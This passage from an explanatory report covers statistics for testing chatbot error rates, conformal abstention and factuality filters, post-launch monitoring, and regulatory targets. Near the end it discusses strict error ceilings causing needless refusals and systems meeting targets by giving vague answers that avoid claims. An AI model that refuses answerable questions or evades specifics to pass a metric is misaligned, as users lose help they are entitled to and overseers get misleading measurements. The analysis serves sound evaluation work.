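For small rates, the solution is close to r = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 300 answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The two correct answers from Terven and colleagues' filter are compatible with a true error rate as high as 78%. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

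If a test finds some errors, it needs more answers to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% | Answers needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The tester has to choose the number of answers in advance. If the tester grades 300 answers, finds one error and then extends the test to 470, the system gets a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

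Small tests also fail many systems that are under the ceiling. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without an error. With 1,050 answers and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs a system with a true rate well below the ceiling, a larger test, or both.

Showing that the drug-dose tool meets its ceiling of 0.02% would require about 15,000 answers without an error. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 500 hours to check them, and would have to start again after any major change to the system.

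Comparing two versions takes more answers than checking one against a ceiling. A standard formula gives the number needed for each version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true error rates. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 answers per version, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. Using the same questions for both versions and comparing the results in pairs usually reduces the number of answers needed.

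A measured rate should come with a confidence interval. Five errors in 500 answers is 1%, but the Wilson interval, a standard choice for rates close to zero, runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. The formula in many introductory textbooks gives 0.1% to 1.9%, and it fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval from zero to zero.

### Repeated questions and imperfect graders

All of these numbers assume that the answers are independent. If a chatbot misunderstands a pension rule, it may get every question about that rule wrong, so ten such questions provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. For groups of m related answers, statisticians divide the sample size by:

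1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation ρ is 0 if the answers in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always all correct or all wrong. Suppose a tester grades 300 answers from 60 conversations, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. These are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent answers, so finding no errors would only show that the error rate is below about 3%.

Do Rosario and colleagues had 18 questions without a supporting document and asked each one three times. OpenAI's product answered in 12 of the 54 trials. Their 95% interval of 13% to 35% treats the trials as independent. If the three trials of a question always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 18 trials, and the interval would be about 9% to 45%. The right width is probably between these two.

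Grading mistakes add further uncertainty. If a grader wrongly flags even 1% of good answers, it will almost always flag at least one in a 300-answer test, so people have to check each flagged answer by hand. Missed errors are harder to deal with because nobody looks at the answers the grader accepted. If the grader catches only 80% of errors and flags none in 300 answers, the test shows an error rate below 1.25%, rather than below 1%.

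Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measured how often their automatic graders were wrong and added an allowance for those mistakes. On short trivia answers, they checked 100 of the grader's decisions by hand and found no mistakes, so they allowed for a true error rate up to one percentage point above the measured rate. On a set with longer answers, a grader that compared words made 45 mistakes in 100. They replaced it with a language model and adjusted the model's threshold until it made four mistakes in 100, which gave an allowance of five points. With that allowance, even a system with no detected errors could not be shown to meet a 1% ceiling.

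### Choosing a filter threshold with a guarantee

A developer can choose a filter's threshold by trying several on marked answers and picking one with an acceptable error rate. But the chosen threshold may have looked good by luck. Several methods correct for this and give a statistical guarantee, although they limit different quantities:

| Method | What it limits | How firm the limit is |
|---|---|---|
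| Selective prediction with a binomial test | Share of delivered answers that are wrong | Holds with a stated confidence, such as 95% |
| Conformal abstention | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Holds on average |
| Conformal factuality | Share of responses with any false claim | Holds on average |

In selective prediction, a system decides which of its answers to deliver. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, choose the rule for this decision as follows:

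1. They fix a list of 23 candidate rules, such as "deliver the answer if three new attempts at the problem all agree with it".
2. They apply every rule to answers already marked right or wrong, and count how many it delivers and how many of those are wrong.
3. For each rule, they calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the ceiling.
4. They accept a rule only if this chance is below 0.05 / 23, or about 0.2%.
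5. They use the accepted rule that delivers the most answers.

Dividing the significance level by 23 corrects for the fact that 23 rules each have a chance to pass by luck, but it also means each rule needs more data. To show a rate below 1%, a rule tested alone needs about 300 error-free answers, and one tested as part of a group of 23 needs about 610.

Lee and colleagues tested this on answers to competition mathematics problems from five versions of a small model, of which 4.26% were wrong. They divided the answers in 15 different ways into a part for choosing the rule and a part for testing it:

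| Ceiling | Divisions in which a rule passed | Average share of answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 of 15 | 79% |
| 1.5% | 15 of 15 | 76% |
| 1% | 15 of 15 | 72% |
| 0.75% | 12 of 15 | 57% |
| 0.5% | 5 of 15 | 23% |

If no rule passed in a division, the averages count its coverage as zero. Coverage falls sharply for error targets below 1%, partly because there were too few marked answers to prove such a low rate.

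The table is also somewhat optimistic. In a stricter version of the test that allowed for how Lee and colleagues had picked their 23 rules, a rule passed in only half of 20 repeats at 1.5%, a quarter at 1% and none at 0.5%. The five models had also attempted the same 500 problems, so the answers were not independent. Factual questions may be harder, because solving a mathematics problem again is a better check than recalling a fact again.

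Conformal abstention needs less data for a given ceiling but guarantees less. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a model give its most likely answer and ten more random ones, then counted how many of the ten agreed with it. The system abstains if the count is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they use n calibration questions with known answers and choose the lowest one that satisfies:

(wrong answers delivered + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

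where α is the ceiling. With 999 calibration questions and a ceiling of 2%, the system may deliver up to 19 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next question is one the system gets wrong.

This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from a particular set could let through more than 2%. An exact binomial test at 95% confidence would allow only 12 wrong answers out of 999. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe several stricter guarantees of this kind.

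The ceiling also covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system abstains from answering. If the system answers 40% of questions and gives wrong answers to 2% of all questions, then 5% of its answers are wrong. A developer who reads the 2% as a residual rate would greatly underestimate how often the system's answers are wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose this measure because a stricter threshold can only lower it. However, a stricter threshold can raise the residual rate. On NQ-Open, raising the confidence threshold from 65% to 85% increased the error rate of Terven and colleagues' simple filter from 63% to 100%, because at 85% the filter released only one answer, which was wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes newer methods that limit the residual rate directly, including COIN, which uses upper confidence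 bounds to set the threshold.

### Removing claims instead of whole answers

For longer responses, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims and keep the rest. Their calibration has four steps:

1. A model splits each calibration response into claims and scores them, for example by how many of five other responses to the same prompt contain the same claim.
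2. People mark every claim as true or false.
3. For each response, a program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all of its false claims.
4. The program sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration responses and a ceiling of 10%, the program picks the 90th-lowest threshold. If a new response comes from the same source as the other 99, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chosen threshold therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough to remove all of the new response's false claims.

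By the same reasoning, a ceiling as strict as 1% requires at least 99 calibration responses. With exactly 99, the program has to use the highest threshold that any of them needed, so one badly wrong response could lead the system to delete most of what it writes.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, so the results are now historical. On short biographies, the system deleted about half of the claims, which raised the share of responses with no false claims from roughly 30% to 80%. One response had listed four people called John Estes. The filtered version kept only Sleepy John Estes, his occupation as a blues musician, and the years of his birth and death.

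The study used only 50 prompts from each dataset, half for calibration and half for testing. The share of fully correct responses had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits. The average was close to the target, but a developer has only one calibration set and could easily miss the target by several percentage points.

An empty response contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under this guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative responses. They recommend also reporting how many responses still contain any claims and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. Like a minimum coverage, these figures guard against meeting the target with empty or uninformative responses.

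### When the guarantee lapses

All three guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions as closely as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. It fails if customers start asking about a new product, or if the developer calibrated on tidier questions than users write. It also fails if the model, prompt or filter changes, because the scores may no longer mean the same thing.

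Chen and colleagues found that the factuality guarantee did not hold when the questions differed from the calibration data or when the input included distracting material. A change of questions can have a large effect. The error rate of Terven and colleagues' separately trained filter, which had no formal guarantee, roughly tripled when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open without recalibrating it.

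An error rate can stay within its ceiling even when the guarantee no longer applies. *CARE* (2026) used conformal thresholds to limit how often medical summaries left out important information. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the failure rate stayed within the 15% ceiling in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds were stricter than necessary, which left a margin for the change. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for each new setting, because the margin may not be large enough elsewhere.

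Even when the questions haven't changed, the guarantee covers only the overall error rate. A system could have an error rate of 0.5% on nine-tenths of its answers and 5.5% on the rest, and still meet a 1% ceiling. If the remaining tenth are about drug doses, those answers need their own ceiling and calibration answers.

### Tracking the rate after launch

A fixed regression set is a collection of questions that the developer asks the system again after every change. Because the questions stay the same, the developer can see which answers got worse. The set should include every question for which users have reported a serious error. But the developer will gradually adjust the system to pass these questions, so a good result doesn't show the error rate on new ones.

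A hidden question set, which the people who write prompts and tune filters don't see, gives a fairer estimate of the error rate. It needs new questions regularly because facts change and because investigating a failure reveals the question to those people.

Developers also need to check the test itself. Before their main run, Do Rosario and colleagues tried their system on 107 difficult questions and found five faults, one of which would have recorded every abstention as a wrong answer. They also confirmed which model CustomGPT.ai's product was using before each run, and stopped the run if it had changed. Without such a check, a developer might attribute a change in results to a new prompt when a change of model caused it.

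Neither set measures the error rate in real use, so the developer also has to grade a random sample of live answers. If the ceiling is 1% and reviewers grade 1,000 answers a month, four or fewer errors would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the ceiling, and 16 or more would show that it is above. Five to 15 errors would be inconclusive. The developer should decide in advance how to handle that result, for example by combining several months of data or grading more answers.

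Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Confirming the result on a second sample before withdrawing a system would avoid most of these, although for severe errors it may be safer to withdraw the system first.

Reviewing more of the riskiest answers makes better use of reviewers' time, as long as they also sample the rest. Suppose a filter rates 5% of delivered answers as risky, and reviewers grade 300 risky answers and 300 others. They find 15 errors among the risky ones (5%) and one among the others (0.33%). The overall rate is then:

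0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.33% = 0.57%

Most of the errors come from the answers that looked safe. Reviewers who checked only the risky answers would therefore miss most of the errors that users received, even though they would catch most of the errors in the answers they checked. The error rate for the safe-looking answers is also very uncertain, since one error in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

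The developer should also sort errors by severity and set a separate ceiling for each class. For the pension chatbot, a misspelled name might be minor, a wrong office address moderate, and a wrong deadline for transferring a pension severe. With only a single rate, a drop in minor errors could hide an increase in severe ones. Severe errors should be rarer, so measuring their rate takes larger samples. A developer will often have to investigate each one instead of waiting for a reliable rate.

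Any change to the model, prompt, filter or document collection requires a new run of both question sets and, if the filter has a calibrated threshold, new calibration answers. A change of grader requires regrading some old answers, because otherwise a stricter grader would make the system look worse.

### Published targets and official rules

Few organisations have published a maximum acceptable rate of false answers. OpenAI's system cards, for example, report measured error rates but no limit that a model must meet before release.

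Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In 2024 the Office of the Texas Attorney General said its investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Under the settlement, described in Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, the company must disclose how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them. Pieces denies wrongdoing.

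Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries would take about 300,000 summaries without one. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, an AI flags those that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can't show that the rate is that low unless someone also measures how many severe errors the AI misses.

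China has a national standard with numeric pass marks, but these hardly limit ordinary factual errors. The standard took effect in November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. A separate clause calls for providers to reduce erroneous content but sets no numeric target.

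The standard includes gross inaccuracy among its 31 risks, but only for sensitive services such as medical or financial information. It suggests a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with as few as 20 on this risk. A medical service could therefore fail all 20 and still score 99% by passing the rest.

The standard's testing rules are more useful. Providers should update the question bank at least once a month and repeat their safety assessment after important model updates. They should also keep at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, which guards against excessive caution. But the standard says models should refuse only extreme questions or attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer everything else. It is unclear whether "I don't know" would count as an answer. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, notes that such standards are formally recommendations but become obligations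 in practice when regulators use them for enforcement.

In the United States, NIST's profile of generative AI is voluntary and sets no maximum rate of confabulation. It suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them to decide whether to deploy a system. It also advises them to check sources and citations before deployment and during ongoing monitoring.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also monitor the system after it goes on sale. The Act doesn't define an appropriate error rate, and many ordinary chatbots don't count as high-risk.

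Courts come closest to allowing no confabulations, since a judge can penalise a lawyer for a single invented citation. But that rule applies to the lawyer who files the document, not to the company that made the AI.

### Whether a numeric ceiling helps

Setting a maximum error rate gives a team an agreed reason to delay a release, which is hard to agree on once a launch date is close. It also makes a supplier's promise easier to check. Texas could challenge Pieces because the company had published a number, which is much easier to test than a promise of "industry-leading accuracy".

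The main objection to a target is that people will find ways to meet it without making the system more reliable. They might test only easy questions, which a random sample of live answers prevents, or classify awkward errors as minor, which independent graders make harder. They might also let the system avoid specific claims. This is the hardest to prevent, because a vague answer counts towards coverage. Chen and colleagues' check on whether a response contains enough information to answer the question would catch many vague answers.

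A strict ceiling can also cause needless refusals. At its strictest setting, the self-questioning method that Şenol tested lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided. A minimum coverage limits this loss but doesn't show whether the system is abstaining on the right questions. A developer can find out by grading some of the withheld answers.

Sometimes no threshold will satisfy both the ceiling and the minimum coverage. The target is still useful then, because it shows the system isn't ready for that purpose and needs better documents, a better model or a narrower range of questions. Relaxing the ceiling is reasonable only if the original cost estimates were wrong.

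A numerical target makes good sense for ordinary errors, where the ceiling is around 1%, because a few hundred to a few thousand graded answers are enough to check it. For severe errors that should happen less than once in 10,000 answers, a developer usually can't show before launch that the system meets the ceiling. Limiting the harm a wrong answer can do, for example by having a pharmacist confirm every dose, is then safer than relying on an unmeasured rate.
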